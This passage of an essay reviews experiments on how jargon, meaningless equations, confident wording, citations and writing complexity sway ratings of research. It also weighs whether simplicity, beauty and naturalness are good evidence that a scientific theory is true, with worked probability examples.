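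He also ran an experiment that is relevant to the guru effect. Thirty-nine students read one of two published translations of a paragraph by Descartes, and about half were told who wrote it. Those who knew rated the author's intelligence at 6.5 with the simpler translation and 5.6 with the harder one. Those who didn't know gave ratings of 4.7 and 4.0. Knowing the author raised the ratings, but the harder translation still got lower ones. With about ten people in each group, the experiment could have missed a modest guru effect. It also used a paragraph that students could follow with some effort, while Sperber's argument is about prose that readers fail to understand.

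Hard-to-read text did make its author seem more intelligent when the difficulty had an obvious cause unrelated to the author. Twenty-seven students read an essay printed with either enough toner or too little. Those given the faded copy rated the author's intelligence at 5.0, compared with 4.0 among those given the clear one, apparently because they overcorrected for the bad printing.

These samples are small, and the statistics are weaker than Oppenheimer's description of the effect as "extremely robust" suggests. The paper reports a *p*-value below 0.05 for the comparison of the three versions of the personal statements, but the published test statistic corresponds to about 0.09. The downward trend from simple to complex versions is only narrowly significant at the 0.05 level.

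The students' strategy still has some basis. Oppenheimer cites a finding that students who used more long words in class assignments also got higher exam grades. So long words can go with ability in ordinary writing. A writer who notices only that link will use more of them, even if adding them to an otherwise unchanged text makes its author look less able.

### A meaningless equation

For *The nonsense math effect*, Eriksson (2012) recruited 200 Americans online who said they had a postgraduate degree and experience of reading research. They rated the research quality of two published abstracts on a scale from 0 to 100. One was about food-sharing among foragers in the Torres Strait, and the other was about how a criminal record affects job applications.

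For each person, one of the two abstracts ended with an extra sentence that presented an equation as a mathematical model of "sequential effects". Eriksson had adapted the sentence from an unrelated paper on reaction times. Neither abstract mentioned sequential effects or anything the symbols could stand for.

| Field of degree | People | Average advantage of the abstract with the equation |
|---|---|---|
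| Mathematics, science, technology | 69 | −1.3 points |
| Medicine | 16 | 3.0 |
| Humanities, social science | 84 | 6.6 |
| Other, such as education | 31 | 13.9 |
| All fields | 200 | 4.7 |

The equation's overall advantage was small, at a little over a fifth of a standard deviation. It was statistically reliable in the humanities and social sciences and in the "other" group. Experience of reading research didn't remove it. The most experienced readers, who had read over 100 reports, favoured the equation at least as much as those who had read 10 to 100.

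Eriksson suspects that people without mathematical training can't evaluate the equation, but he didn't test this explanation, and people who choose different fields also differ in other ways. The readers may also have made a fair inference. According to the added sentence, the researchers built a model, which takes extra work, and published papers seldom include a model unrelated to their topic. A reader who can't follow the equation might reasonably give the researchers the benefit of the doubt. As with brain language, that reasoning fails for a generated hypothesis, which can include an equation even if nobody has built a model.

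Eriksson's and Oppenheimer's experiments may have given opposite results partly because Eriksson's equation came at the end, where readers could skip it, while Oppenheimer's long words ran through the whole text. This can't be the whole reason, because Cruz and Lombrozo's jargon raised satisfaction even when it replaced plain words.

### Nonsense that sounds deep or scientific

In *On the reception and detection of pseudo-profound bullshit*, Pennycook, Cheyne and colleagues (2015) tested sentences with no intended meaning. They used two websites that randomly arrange vague buzzwords into grammatical sentences, such as "Wholeness quiets infinite phenomena". In their first study, 280 undergraduates rated ten of these sentences from 1 (not at all profound) to 5 (very profound). The average rating was 2.6, between "somewhat" and "fairly" profound.

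A later study with 114 adults added other kinds of sentences for comparison. The nonsense, which now included some vague tweets by the author Deepak Chopra, had an average rating of 2.72. Motivational quotations averaged 3.05, and plain truths such as "Newborn babies require constant attention" averaged 1.44. The low average for plain truths shows how much the ratings depend on the question asked. Hardly anyone doubts that babies need attention, so that sentence would probably have rated near the top if the question had been about truth.

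The high ratings for nonsense may come partly from a tendency to rate every statement generously, since people who found the nonsense profound also tended to give higher ratings to the plain truths. The instructions may have encouraged this by telling participants to think about what each statement might mean, which implies that it means something. But generosity doesn't fully explain the ratings, because people who did better on reasoning problems gave the nonsense lower ratings (a correlation of −0.33) without clearly doing the same for the motivational quotations (−0.12). The contrast was weaker in a fourth study (−0.21 and −0.14).

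In *Individual differences in receptivity to scientific bullshit*, Evans, Sleegers and Mlakar (2020) asked people to rate the truth of scientific nonsense rather than its depth. They made the nonsense by replacing the central words of real physical laws with random entries from a physics glossary. In one of the resulting sentences, transverse waves are absent when "the total magnetic sublimation through a stiff photon" equals the photon's "scattered matrix". Across three studies, 1,948 people rated such sentences from 1 (not at all truthful) to 5 (very truthful). In the two studies that also included real laws, the nonsense averaged 2.75 and the laws 3.01.

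Both averages are close to the middle of the scale, where they would also be if people had no idea, so they don't show that people believed the nonsense. The study also can't show whether technical terms raised the ratings, because the real laws were full of them too and there were no plain versions for comparison. People could barely tell the two kinds of sentence apart. Those who rated the nonsense as more truthful also rated the real laws as more truthful, with a correlation of 0.62.

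People who did better on a seven-question quiz of general science rated the nonsense about as truthful as everyone else did. This isn't very surprising, since knowing that the centre of the Earth is hot doesn't help anyone check a claim about stiff photons. The result fits the neuroscience studies, where the readers who resisted irrelevant brain detail were experts in neuroscience or had more expertise generally.

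These experiments suggest that difficulty has no fixed effect on ratings. They fit the idea that difficult material impresses people who can't evaluate it, especially when the question is about quality or depth. They give less support to the idea that trust in the author matters, since only the Descartes experiment varied the author's reputation, and it found no guru effect. The studies also differ in their texts, readers and questions all at once, so a proper test would vary the author's reputation, the readers' expertise and the rating question within one experiment.

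A laboratory can't assume that technical wording will affect all its raters' judgments in the same direction. A sleep scientist can easily read "Sleep fragmentation impairs working-memory maintenance" and may even find the plain version amateurish. Oppenheimer raises this possibility, noting that an expert might take a lack of jargon as a sign that the author is an outsider. The technical version might impress or annoy a hospital manager.

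### Confident wording

Confidence is a separate feature from technical language, because a writer can state a simple hypothesis boldly or a technical one hesitantly. But confidence is hard to vary without changing the claim. "Broken sleep may cause the errors" is a weaker claim than "broken sleep causes the errors", so it is more likely to be true. A cleaner experiment would keep the claim the same and change only how sure the author sounds, for example by introducing it with "we suspect that" or "we are certain that".

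The *confidence heuristic* is the habit of treating a source's confidence as a sign of knowledge. In 2004 the psychologists Paul Price and Eric Stone had people compare two invented financial advisers who estimated the probability that stocks would rise. People tended to prefer the adviser who gave more extreme probabilities and to think he knew more, even though he was overconfident.

A simple calculation shows what is wrong with that preference. Suppose two advisers each predict the direction of a stock correctly 70% of the time, but one always claims to be 70% sure and the other 90% sure. A common way to score such forecasts is the *Brier score*, the average squared gap between the stated probability and what happened (1 if the prediction was right, 0 if it was wrong). Lower is better. The cautious adviser scores

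0.7 × (1 − 0.7)² + 0.3 × (0 − 0.7)² = 0.21,

and the bold one scores

0.7 × (1 − 0.9)² + 0.3 × (0 − 0.9)² = 0.25.

The bold adviser knows no more about stocks than the other adviser, and his probabilities are worse. He scores 0.25, the same as someone who always answers "50%", because his overconfidence offsets the benefit of what he knows.

Confidence is informative when people are surer of the things they get right. If a colleague says "I'm certain" about half of her true hypotheses and a tenth of her false ones, the phrase has a likelihood ratio of 5 and raises the probability of a hypothesis from 0.2 to 0.56. If she says it about every hypothesis, it carries no information. Listeners can tell how informative her confidence is only by comparing it with her past results.

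People compare a speaker's confidence with their accuracy when they have the facts. In 2007 Elizabeth Tenney and colleagues had mock jurors evaluate witnesses who made a mistake in their testimony. The mistake damaged the credibility of witnesses who had been confident about it more than that of witnesses who had been unsure, and afterwards a less confident witness could seem more credible than a confident one. In 2013 Sunita Sah and colleagues reported a similar penalty for confident advisers who turned out to be inaccurate. But when information about accuracy was unavailable or costly, confident advisers remained influential whether or not they were accurate.

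Raters of untested hypotheses usually can't tell how well a source's confidence predicts its accuracy. A laboratory could eventually help them by recording how confidently a scientist or language model stated each hypothesis and comparing this with the results.

Citations can also reassure readers who don't check them. In an experiment that Yifan Ding and colleagues published in 2025, people received a chatbot's answers with zero, one or five citations. They trusted answers with citations more, even when the citations were random. Those who looked at the citations reported less trust, but some may have looked because they were already suspicious.

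### Writing complexity before and after language models

Difficult prose is a reasonable clue to good research only if it appears more often in good manuscripts than in bad ones, and those frequencies can change. *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models* (Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues, 2025) is the best example because it compares manuscripts with and without signs of help from a language model.

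The researchers collected 2.1 million preprints, which are papers posted online before or without peer review, from three repositories covering the natural sciences, social sciences and humanities. To detect help from a language model, they had GPT-3.5 rewrite abstracts from before 2023, when ChatGPT was not yet widely used, and then looked for its typical word patterns in later abstracts. Their analysis of writing covers more than 260,000 manuscripts from 2023 and the first half of 2024.

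Their measure of complexity is the Flesch Reading Ease score with its sign reversed. The standard formula for reading ease is

206.835 − 1.015 × (words per sentence) − 84.6 × (syllables per word).

On the Flesch Reading Ease scale, a text with 20 words per sentence and 1.7 syllables per word scores about 43. A text with 25 words per sentence and 1.9 syllables per word scores about 21, which counts as more complex. The formula doesn't measure meaning, so a precise technical term and a pompous synonym with the same number of syllables affect the score equally.

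Kusumegi and colleagues used publication in a peer-reviewed journal or conference by June 2024 as a proxy for each preprint's quality. Among preprints with no sign of a language model, the more complex ones were more likely to have been published. The relationship was reversed among preprints with such signs, which were more complex on average. Both patterns appeared in all three repositories and remained after the researchers controlled for field and month of posting.

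The same reversal appeared in 7,243 submissions to a machine-learning conference, where the researchers could use reviewers' scores instead of publication. It also appeared for syllables per word alone, for a grammatical measure and for promotional language.

Kusumegi and colleagues attribute this to language models, which let anyone produce precise, complex writing. Such writing used to require effort and a command of the subject, so it was a rough sign of careful work.

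This explains why the link between complex prose and quality should weaken, but not why it should become negative. If language models gave everyone equally complex prose, the link would fall to zero. It may become negative because authors with the weakest work rely most on the model, in which case complexity partly measures how much of the text the model wrote. Reviewers may also recognize the style and rate the paper lower. The study can't separate these explanations because authors chose whether to use a model and how much.

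For the same reason, the study can't show that using a language model made anyone's research worse. The detection method also examines only abstracts and probably misses authors who edit the model's text heavily, so some assisted manuscripts will be in the unassisted group.

The measure of quality also depends on the judgment of reviewers who read the prose. If complex writing impresses them, as an equation impressed some of Eriksson's participants, that could partly explain the positive link between complexity and quality in unassisted manuscripts. The study shows that complex writing was once associated with reviewers' approval, but not that it was associated with truth.

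Even if the links reflect real quality, complexity may now be a poor guide to it. Suppose complex prose appears in 60% of good unassisted manuscripts and 40% of weak ones, a likelihood ratio of 1.5. Suppose also that it appears in 60% of good assisted manuscripts and 70% of weak ones, a ratio of about 0.86. If half of the good manuscripts and half of the weak ones are assisted, complex prose appears in 60% of all good manuscripts and 55% of all weak ones, a ratio of about 1.09. A reader who can't tell which manuscripts had help should then almost ignore complexity. A reader who still treats it as a sign of quality will overrate the assisted manuscripts in particular.

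Editors and reviewers also have more manuscripts to judge. After authors started using language models, their output rose by 36% to 60%, depending on the repository, compared with similar authors who hadn't. Kusumegi and colleagues worry that editors and reviewers who can no longer judge a paper by its writing will rely on the author's reputation and institution instead. That would undo one benefit of language models, because the largest gains in output were among researchers with Asian names, many of whom probably write in English as a second language.

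These data end in mid-2024, and Kusumegi and colleagues expect that more capable models could strengthen, weaken or reverse the patterns. Reviewers of a manuscript can also examine its methods and results, while someone rating untested hypotheses may have only a paragraph of prose.

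## Simplicity, elegance and beauty as guides to truth

The number of causes in a hypothesis is part of what it claims, unlike long words or an equation, which a writer can add without changing the claim. People who rate a one-cause explanation above a two-cause one may therefore be responding to something that bears on its truth. Isaac Newton advised against admitting more causes than the facts require because, he wrote, nature is "pleased with simplicity". Some later physicists went further and trusted theories because they were beautiful.

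### Simple, unified, elegant, beautiful

Writers often use these four words together, but a theory can have one of the qualities and lack the others.

*Simplicity* can mean few causes, few kinds of object, few adjustable constants or short equations. Ockham's razor, the advice not to assume more than necessary, is therefore a family of rules, as the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science points out. *Unification* means explaining different phenomena with the same principles, as Newton did for falling apples and the orbit of the Moon. *Elegance* usually means reaching a result economically or ingeniously, and scientists use the word for experiments and proofs as well as theories. *Beauty* is the hardest to define because it depends on how a person responds.

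The claim that broken sleep causes the nurses' errors is simple. The broader claim that it also causes their needle injuries and their car accidents on the way home would unify more, but it can't be more probable, because by the conjunction rule two claims together are never more probable than either one alone.

### The loveliest explanation and the likeliest

Philosophers call qualities such as simplicity, precision, scope and unification *explanatory virtues*, because they seem to make an explanation better. Many also think that people reason by *inference to the best explanation*, accepting the hypothesis that would best explain the evidence. In a 1991 book on the subject, Peter Lipton pointed out that "best" can mean either the *likeliest* explanation, which the evidence makes most probable, or the *loveliest*, which would give the most understanding if it were true.

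How lovely an explanation is can differ from how likely it is. The claim that opium puts people to sleep because of its "dormitive power" is very likely true but explains almost nothing. A conspiracy theory that accounts for every odd detail of an event may be lovely but very unlikely.

If "best" means likeliest, the advice to infer the best explanation is nearly empty, because it amounts to accepting the most probable hypothesis and gives no way to find it. Lipton therefore defended the more interesting claim that people use an explanation's loveliness, meaning how much understanding it would provide if true, as a guide to its likeliness. One objection he considered is that loveliness, unlike truth, depends on the audience. Another is that the actual world need not be the one that would be loveliest to explain. Lipton replied to the second partly by saying that any account of how people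 reason beyond their data faces a similar question. That is fair, but it doesn't settle whether a particular virtue goes with truth, and the answer may differ from one virtue to another.

### When simplicity earns support

Simplicity has the clearest case. Suppose one theory allows 10 outcomes of an experiment and another allows 100, including those 10, and each spreads its probability evenly over the outcomes it allows. The experiment then produces an outcome that both allow. The likelihood ratio is

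(1/10) / (1/100) = 10,

so the result favours the first theory by 10 to 1. If the two theories were equally probable beforehand, the first now has a probability of 10/11, or about 0.91.

Statisticians call this effect the *Bayesian Occam's razor*, because a theory with more adjustable constants can usually fit more outcomes. The gain comes from sharper prediction, whether the theory is beautiful or ugly. A beautiful theory that allowed all 100 outcomes would gain nothing over its rival. Sharper prediction also carries a risk, because if the flexible theory is true, there is a 90% chance that the outcome will fall outside the 10 allowed by the sharper theory and refute it.

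An untested hypothesis doesn't yet have the support that comes from passing a test it could have failed. A fit with known results is weaker evidence if the author chose the hypothesis to fit them. A language model given a puzzling finding in its prompt can easily produce a neat hypothesis that "predicts" exactly that finding.

The rarity of the causes can also justify preferring a single cause. Suppose that two hospital wards each have a 1% chance of a sharp rise in errors on any given night. If the wards are independent, the chance that both have one on the same night is 0.01%. If there is a 0.5% chance of a computer failure that would disrupt both wards, the failure is 50 times as likely as coincidence to explain a double rise. But if such failures happen on only one night in 50,000, coincidence is five times as likely as the failure. So the simpler explanation is more probable only when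 its single cause is more common than the coincidence.

### How much evidence outweighs simplicity?

Lombrozo (2007), in *Simplicity and probability in causal explanation*, tested whether people make this comparison correctly. Participants read about an alien with sore "minttels" and purple spots. One disease causes both symptoms, and two others cause one each. When participants weren't told how common the diseases were, 96% found the single disease the most satisfying explanation. Vrantsidis and Lombrozo (2022) explain that such a choice can be sensible because diseases are generally rare, so having one is more likely than having two.

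In the second experiment, 144 students also learned how many of the planet's 750 aliens had each disease. Some were told that 50 aliens had the disease that causes both symptoms, while 610 and 620 had the other two diseases, respectively. With those numbers, an alien was about ten times as likely to have both of the common diseases as to have the rare one (a probability of 0.67 against 0.07). Over a third of these students still chose the rare disease.

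Lombrozo fitted a curve to the choices in all eight versions of the problem. Participants behaved as if the one-disease explanation had started out about four times as probable as the two-disease one, with an uncertainty range from 2.3 to 6. The two-disease explanation therefore had to be roughly four times as likely before half of them preferred it. This estimate describes the group as a whole, and individual students may have ignored the numbers or followed them exactly. Most could do the arithmetic, since 69% solved a separate problem that required multiplying two probabilities.

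A third experiment showed that the choice can also distort memory. Participants watched a series of aliens being tested for each disease and had to estimate the frequencies themselves. When the two-disease explanation was twice as likely, participants who still chose the single disease later estimated that 19% of aliens had that disease. Those who chose the two diseases estimated 8%, close to the true figure of about 7%.

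The preference for simpler explanations was much weaker when participants were given the relevant number. In the fourth experiment, some read that about 73 aliens had both common diseases, while 50 had the single one. Only 17% of them chose the simpler explanation, compared with 61% of those given the same odds without that sentence. Asking for the "most likely" explanation instead of the "most satisfying" one had less effect, and 46% chose the simpler one. That group had only 24 people, and those who got the arithmetic problem wrong were more likely to choose the single disease. So people seem to fall back on simplicity when they lack a probability or can't work it out.

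People may also judge an explanation's simplicity by how many of its causes are unexplained, rather than by how many it has in total. Pacer and Lombrozo (2017) defined simplicity this way in *Ockham's Razor Cuts to the Root*. Suppose night work leads to both broken sleep and missed meals, which together lead to errors. This explanation has three causes, but only night work is unexplained. By this measure, it is simpler than an explanation that cites only broken sleep and missed meals and leaves both unexplained.

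The preference also depends on how the causes produce their effects. In *Causal Structure and Probability Information Modulate the Preference for Simple Explanations*, 544 adults preferred one cause to two most strongly when explaining two independent effects. The preference was modest when a single effect needed both causes, and it reversed under another arrangement. Johnson, Valenti and Keil (2019) suggest in *Simplicity and complexity preferences in causal explanation* that the preference might go either way because people respond both to prior probability, which is generally higher for simple explanations, and to fit with the data, which is often better for complex ones. This may be why other studies have found a preference for more causes.

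Neglecting causes that an explanation leaves out can also make it look better than it is. *Inside Ockham’s Razor* uses the example of a clock that keeps bad time, either because of misplaced spring plugs or because of worn gears together with a winding fault. Suppose the plugs are misplaced in 40% of such clocks, the gears are worn in 60% and the winding is faulty in 60%, all independently. Someone who compares 0.40 with 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36 will blame the plugs. But if the explanation is that the plugs are the *only* fault, the gears and winding must also be sound, and the probability is

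0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.064.

The probability that the gears are worn, the winding is faulty and the plugs are sound is 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.216, more than three times as high. In comments reported by Neuroscience News, Vrantsidis recommends explicitly considering absent or unmentioned causes.

The correction matters a great deal for common causes but hardly at all for rare ones. Understaffing and heavy workloads are common in hospitals, so anyone who blames the nurses' errors on broken sleep alone must also assume that neither contributed.

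### Why easy things might seem both beautiful and true

In mathematics and physics, people talk more about beauty than about the number of causes. Reber, Brun and Mitterndorfer (2008), in *The use of heuristics in intuitive mathematical judgment*, tested one ingredient of beauty, symmetry. They showed people additions made of patterns and asked them to decide quickly whether each was correct. People accepted more additions when the patterns were symmetric, whether the answers were right or wrong. If symmetry had simply made the sums easier to work out, it should have helped people reject the wrong answers.

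The *fluency theory of beauty* offers an explanation of why people connect beauty with truth. As *A volitional account of aesthetic experience* summarizes the theory, symmetry, familiarity and clarity all make a thing easier to process. This ease is pleasant, and people attribute the pleasure to the thing itself and call it beautiful. Ease also makes statements seem truer, so the same feeling could produce both judgments, and beauty and truth would then seem connected even if they were unrelated.

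The theory works better for patterns than for difficult ideas. Some researchers object that ease explains only *prettiness*, and that people find beauty in new or complex things they expect to be able to understand. *The Biological Basis of Mathematical Beauty* compared the five equations that mathematicians rated most beautiful with the five they rated least beautiful. The two groups were broadly similar in size, symmetry and number of symbols, so the mathematicians probably weren't responding to how the equations looked on the page.

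Inglis and Aberdein (2014), in *Beauty Is Not Simplicity*, asked 255 mathematicians, more than half of them doctoral students, to think of a proof they had recently read. The mathematicians then rated how accurately each of 80 adjectives described it. Some of the correlations with "beautiful" were:

| Adjective | Correlation with "beautiful" |
|---|---|
| Elegant | 0.75 |
| Enlightening | 0.57 |
| Deep | 0.53 |
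| Clear | 0.27 |
| Rigorous | 0.22 |
| Simple | 0.08 |
| Difficult | 0.08 |
| Plausible | −0.02 |

Many mathematicians have said that a beautiful proof is a simple one, but ratings of beauty and simplicity were almost unrelated. The fluency theory also seems to predict a stronger correlation, unless the proofs that experts find easy differ from those they would call simple. Inglis and Aberdein suggest that memory explains the traditional view. Simple sentences are easier to remember, and if the same is true of proofs, a mathematician who tries to recall a beautiful proof will tend to think of a simple one.

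The high figure for "enlightening" supports the mathematician Gian-Carlo Rota, who argued that people who call mathematics beautiful really mean that it is enlightening. If he was right, a sense of beauty is no more reliable than a sense of understanding, which people can have even when they don't understand. Kinnear and Inglis (2025), in *Does understanding moderate aesthetic appraisals of proofs?*, found a moderate association between how well undergraduates said they understood a proof and how highly they rated its aesthetic value.

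The figure for "plausible" is less informative than it looks, because calling a proof plausible is faint praise. An argument also has to be valid to count as a proof, so a study of accepted proofs can't show whether beauty helps to separate true claims from false ones.

If mathematicians shared a standard of beauty, they could at least use it in the same way, but the evidence that they share one is mixed. In *Do mathematicians agree about mathematical beauty?*, Sa, Alcock and colleagues (2024) found agreement within and between groups of British mathematicians, Chinese mathematicians and British undergraduates. In *Diversity in Proof Appraisal*, Inglis and Aberdein found widespread disagreement among mathematicians about the qualities of a single proof. They also reported, in *Are aesthetic judgements purely aesthetic?*, that mathematicians' judgments tend to move towards those of other people.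 But in *Judgments of mathematical beauty are resistant to revision through external opinion*, Zhang and Zeki (2022) gave 100 mathematicians invented expert ratings of 60 equations and found that they mostly kept to their own ratings. However, these mathematicians had already rated every equation once and may have wanted to be consistent.

### The physicists' argument

Paul Dirac, one of the founders of quantum mechanics, wrote in 1963 that beauty in one's equations matters more than agreement with experiment. He gave the example of Erwin Schrödinger, who found an equation for the electron that was consistent with Einstein's theory of relativity. It gave wrong results for the hydrogen atom, so Schrödinger put it aside and published a version that left out relativity. Dirac thought Schrödinger should have trusted the first equation, because the wrong results came from not accounting for the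 electron's spin.

Steven Weinberg, who shared a Nobel Prize for unifying two forces of nature, gave a more cautious defence in *Dreams of a Final Theory* (1992). He compared the physicist to a trainer who calls a racehorse beautiful. The trainer is expressing a feeling, but years of watching horses win and lose have shaped it. For Weinberg, a beautiful theory has simple ideas and a sense of inevitability, meaning that nobody could change one part without ruining the rest.

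Their argument goes roughly like this:

1. The most successful theories of fundamental physics are beautiful.
2. Physicists could see that they were beautiful before the decisive tests.
3. The match is no accident, either because the basic laws of nature are beautiful (Dirac) or because nature has trained physicists' taste (Weinberg).
4. Whatever produced the match in the past also applies to theories that nobody has tested.
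5. So, of two untested theories with equal evidence, the more beautiful one is more likely to be true.

This conclusion is much weaker than Dirac's aphorism. It is only that beauty is some evidence of truth, which is no reason to disregard an experiment. Dirac's own example doesn't provide one either. Schrödinger's first equation turned out to be useful for particles without spin, but it didn't describe the electron, as the experiments had shown.

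Part of Weinberg's argument also does not depend on beauty. A theory that nobody can adjust makes precise predictions, and if those predictions come true, the theory gains support as in the 10-to-1 calculation.

Few physicists seem to accept the strong version. *Beauty is truth* (Spencer, 2022), a report for the religion and society think tank Theos, presents a 2021 survey of 3,442 physicists and biologists in India, Italy, the UK and the US. Of the physicists, 70% rejected Dirac's aphorism and 9% accepted it. Across both fields, 27% agreed that mathematical beauty is a good indicator of scientific truth, while 34% disagreed.

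Yet beauty appears to influence more scientists than endorse it as a guide to truth. Asked what happens when they encounter beauty in their work, 42% said it gives them more confidence in their results, 35% said it makes them think they are on the right road to the truth, and only 13% said it makes them think they should re-check their work. These questions covered every kind of beauty, including that of data and experiments, so the answers are compatible with doubts about mathematical beauty. The response rate was only 15%, although the organizers presented the survey as a study of well-being to avoid attracting mainly people who care about beauty.

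When describing beauty, physicists more often mentioned symmetry and simplicity, while biologists more often mentioned complexity. Members of a panel drawn from both fields could therefore agree to favour beautiful hypotheses but choose different ones.

### Forgotten failures and trained taste

A list of beautiful theories that succeeded can't show that beauty is a guide to truth. Suppose that physicists had proposed 100 theories, with these results:

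| | Confirmed | Refuted or abandoned |
|---|---|---|
| Beautiful | 8 | 72 |
| Ugly | 2 | 18 |

Eight of the ten successful theories are beautiful, but so are 72 of the 90 failed ones. The likelihood ratio is therefore 0.8 / 0.8 = 1, and a beautiful theory has the same 10% chance of success as an ugly one. If only 36 of the failures had been beautiful, the ratio would be 2, and beauty would be a useful clue. Someone who remembers only the successes can't tell these two cases apart.

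Textbooks leave out most failures, so filling in the table for real theories would take much historical work. Historians would also need judgments of beauty made before the theories were tested, because success may change what people find beautiful. The philosopher James McAllister called this process the *aesthetic induction* in *Beauty and Revolution in Science* (1996). Scientists come to value the features of theories that have worked, so a successful theory looks more beautiful over time, and so do new theories that resemble it.

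McAllister's account undermines the claim that physicists saw the beauty first, but it also resembles Weinberg's story about the horse trainer. On this account, taste can be useful as long as the next true theory resembles earlier ones, but it will fail when physics changes direction, which is when physicists most need guidance.

According to Inglis and Aberdein, the philosopher Cain Todd argues instead that if scientists' judgments of beauty are about whether a theory fits the facts, they aren't aesthetic judgments, even if scientists call the theory beautiful.

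### Five beautiful theories

In 1596 Johannes Kepler proposed an explanation of why there were six planets and why they were spaced as they were. There are exactly five regular solids, including the cube and the tetrahedron, and Kepler placed one in each of the five gaps between the planets' spheres. The tetrahedron between Jupiter and Mars, for example, makes Jupiter's sphere three times as large as Mars's, while Jupiter is on average about 3.4 times as far from the Sun as Mars. Kepler improved the fit by giving the spheres thickness, to allow for each planet's changing distance from the Sun. The theory was unified and elegant, but it was wrong. It allowed for only six planets, and astronomers found a seventh, Uranus, in 1781.

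Kepler's lasting discovery, that planets move in ellipses, offended the taste of his contemporaries, who considered circles perfect, and Galileo never adopted it. Later physicists came to admire it, as McAllister's account predicts.

General relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, is the best example for the other side. Einstein wrote to a friend in November 1915 that the theory was of incomparable beauty, years before its most famous test, the 1919 measurement of the bending of starlight. But he had already calculated that the theory accounted for a small unexplained drift in Mercury's orbit, about 43 arcseconds per century, without any adjustable constant. A rival explanation, an unseen planet near the Sun, could have produced many different drifts depending on the planet's mass and position. The drift therefore favoured Einstein's theory for the same reason that the outcome favoured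 the sharper theory in the 10-to-1 example.

The Dirac equation of 1928 also supports the argument from beauty, up to a point. Dirac was looking for an equation of a particular mathematical form that would combine quantum mechanics with relativity. The one he found gave the electron's spin, which he had not built into it. It also had puzzling extra solutions, which led him in 1931 to predict a particle like the electron but with a positive charge. Carl Anderson discovered it the following year.

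The theory that grew out of this equation, quantum electrodynamics, makes some of the most accurate predictions in science. To get them, physicists have to remove infinities from their calculations by a procedure called renormalization. Dirac considered his equation beautiful, but he found renormalization ugly and never accepted it, despite the theory's success. Most younger physicists got used to it.

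In 1974 Howard Georgi and Sheldon Glashow proposed that three of the four known forces are aspects of a single force, described by a symmetry called SU(5). The theory explained why the charges of the electron and the proton balance exactly. It also implied that protons decay, after an average of at most about 10³¹ years in the simplest version. Physicists could test this by watching many protons at once. A tank of 3,000 tonnes of water contains about 10³³ protons, so it should produce at least about 100 decays a year. Detectors of this size started running in the early 1980s and found no convincing decays, which ruled out the simplest version.

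Supersymmetry, the last of the five, proposes that every known particle has an undiscovered partner. Many theorists expected the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator near Geneva, to find some of these partners, but it has not. This doesn't refute the theory, which doesn't fix the partners' masses, so they could be too heavy for the collider to produce. But that flexibility also makes the theory's predictions less precise. The symmetry may be beautiful, but the theory isn't simple when measured by its adjustable constants, since even the simplest realistic version adds over a hundred.

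With the two ugly successes included, the cases fill three of the four cells:

| | Held up | Failed, or not confirmed |
|---|---|---|
| Beautiful | General relativity, Dirac equation | Nested solids, simplest SU(5), supersymmetry so far |
| Ugly to some contemporaries | Elliptical orbits, renormalization | |

These cases prove that beauty is neither necessary nor sufficient for success, but they can't show how informative it is, because they are famous examples rather than a representative sample. The empty cell, for ugly theories that failed, matters as much as the others. Physicists must have proposed many such theories, but hardly anyone remembers them. Forgetting them makes beauty look like a worse guide than it is, whereas forgetting beautiful failures has the opposite effect.

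### The dispute over naturalness

Many physicists expected the collider to find supersymmetric partners because of *naturalness*, roughly the principle that a theory shouldn't depend on huge numbers cancelling almost exactly. The mass of the Higgs particle seems to require such a cancellation. If current theory holds up to the energies at which quantum gravity becomes important, contributions to the square of that mass must cancel to about one part in 10³⁴. Supersymmetry removes the problem because the partners' contributions cancel the others automatically, but only if the partners aren't too heavy.

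The theoretical physicist Sabine Hossenfelder attacked this reasoning in *Lost in Math* (2018). Calling a coincidence of one part in 10³⁴ improbable requires a probability distribution over the values that could have occurred. Physicists have only one universe to observe, so they can't measure how often the constants of nature take different values. In her view, theorists who assume that constants of ordinary size are likely build their own taste into the calculation and then treat it as a result. She argues that this habit has led physicists to spend decades on theories that experiments haven't supported.

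Defenders reply that naturalness isn't mainly about beauty. The philosopher Porter Williams argued in 2015 that it expresses an expectation that events at large scales don't depend delicately on details at far smaller ones. Engineers can design a bridge without knowing about quarks, and physicists have relied on the same separation at every scale they have explored. Understood this way, the principle rests on past experience and doesn't need a probability distribution over possible universes.

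Defenders of naturalness also point to successes such as the charm quark, whose mass Mary K. Gaillard and Benjamin Lee estimated in 1974, shortly before its discovery. Similar reasoning about cancellations can reproduce their answer, but they relied on measured properties of other particles, so the case doesn't show what naturalness can do without data. The principle also has a serious failure in the energy of empty space. Simple estimates exceed the observed value by up to 120 orders of magnitude, and nobody has found the natural mechanism that ought to explain the difference.

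Some physicists who took naturalness seriously have treated the collider's results as evidence against it. In 2017 Gian Giudice, a theorist at CERN, which runs the collider, wrote of the dawn of a "post-naturalness era" in which the field would need new guiding ideas. Naturalness worked here as a fallible clue should, because it led to an expectation that an experiment could show to be wrong.

A more modest defence is that physicists can use beauty and naturalness to choose what to work on, while still relying on experiments to decide what to believe. This separates pursuing a theory from accepting it, and an elegant theory may well be easier to develop and test. But Hossenfelder's complaint is largely about pursuit. If theorists develop only the ideas they find beautiful, they will have few ugly ones to compare them with, and won't find out whether their taste is a good guide.

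## Agreement with the evaluator's prior beliefs

If McAllister is right, physicists' taste favours theories that resemble earlier successes. Raters in any field may likewise favour a hypothesis because it fits what they already believe. Agreement depends on the reader as well as the text, so it isn't a surface feature. For example, the hypothesis that broken sleep causes the nurses' extra errors may fit a sleep researcher's beliefs but conflict with those of an economist who blames understaffing.

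Relying on prior beliefs is also harder to call a mistake than being impressed by jargon, because people have to start from what they know when they estimate how likely a claim is. The question is when a belief distorts how they judge something else, such as an argument or a study.

### Belief bias and its relatives

*Belief bias* is the tendency to judge an argument by whether its conclusion is believable instead of whether it is sound. Suppose someone argues that night nurses sleep badly and tired people make mistakes, so poor sleep causes the nurses' extra errors. The conclusion doesn't follow, because something else about night work could be the cause. A reader who accepts the argument because the conclusion seems obvious shows belief bias.

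*Confirmation bias* affects how people search for evidence as well as how they judge it. Mahoney (1977), in *Publication Prejudices*, describes it as a tendency to seek out and believe experiences that support one's views, and to ignore or discredit those that don't. A sleep researcher who looks up only studies of sleep is an example of a biased search.

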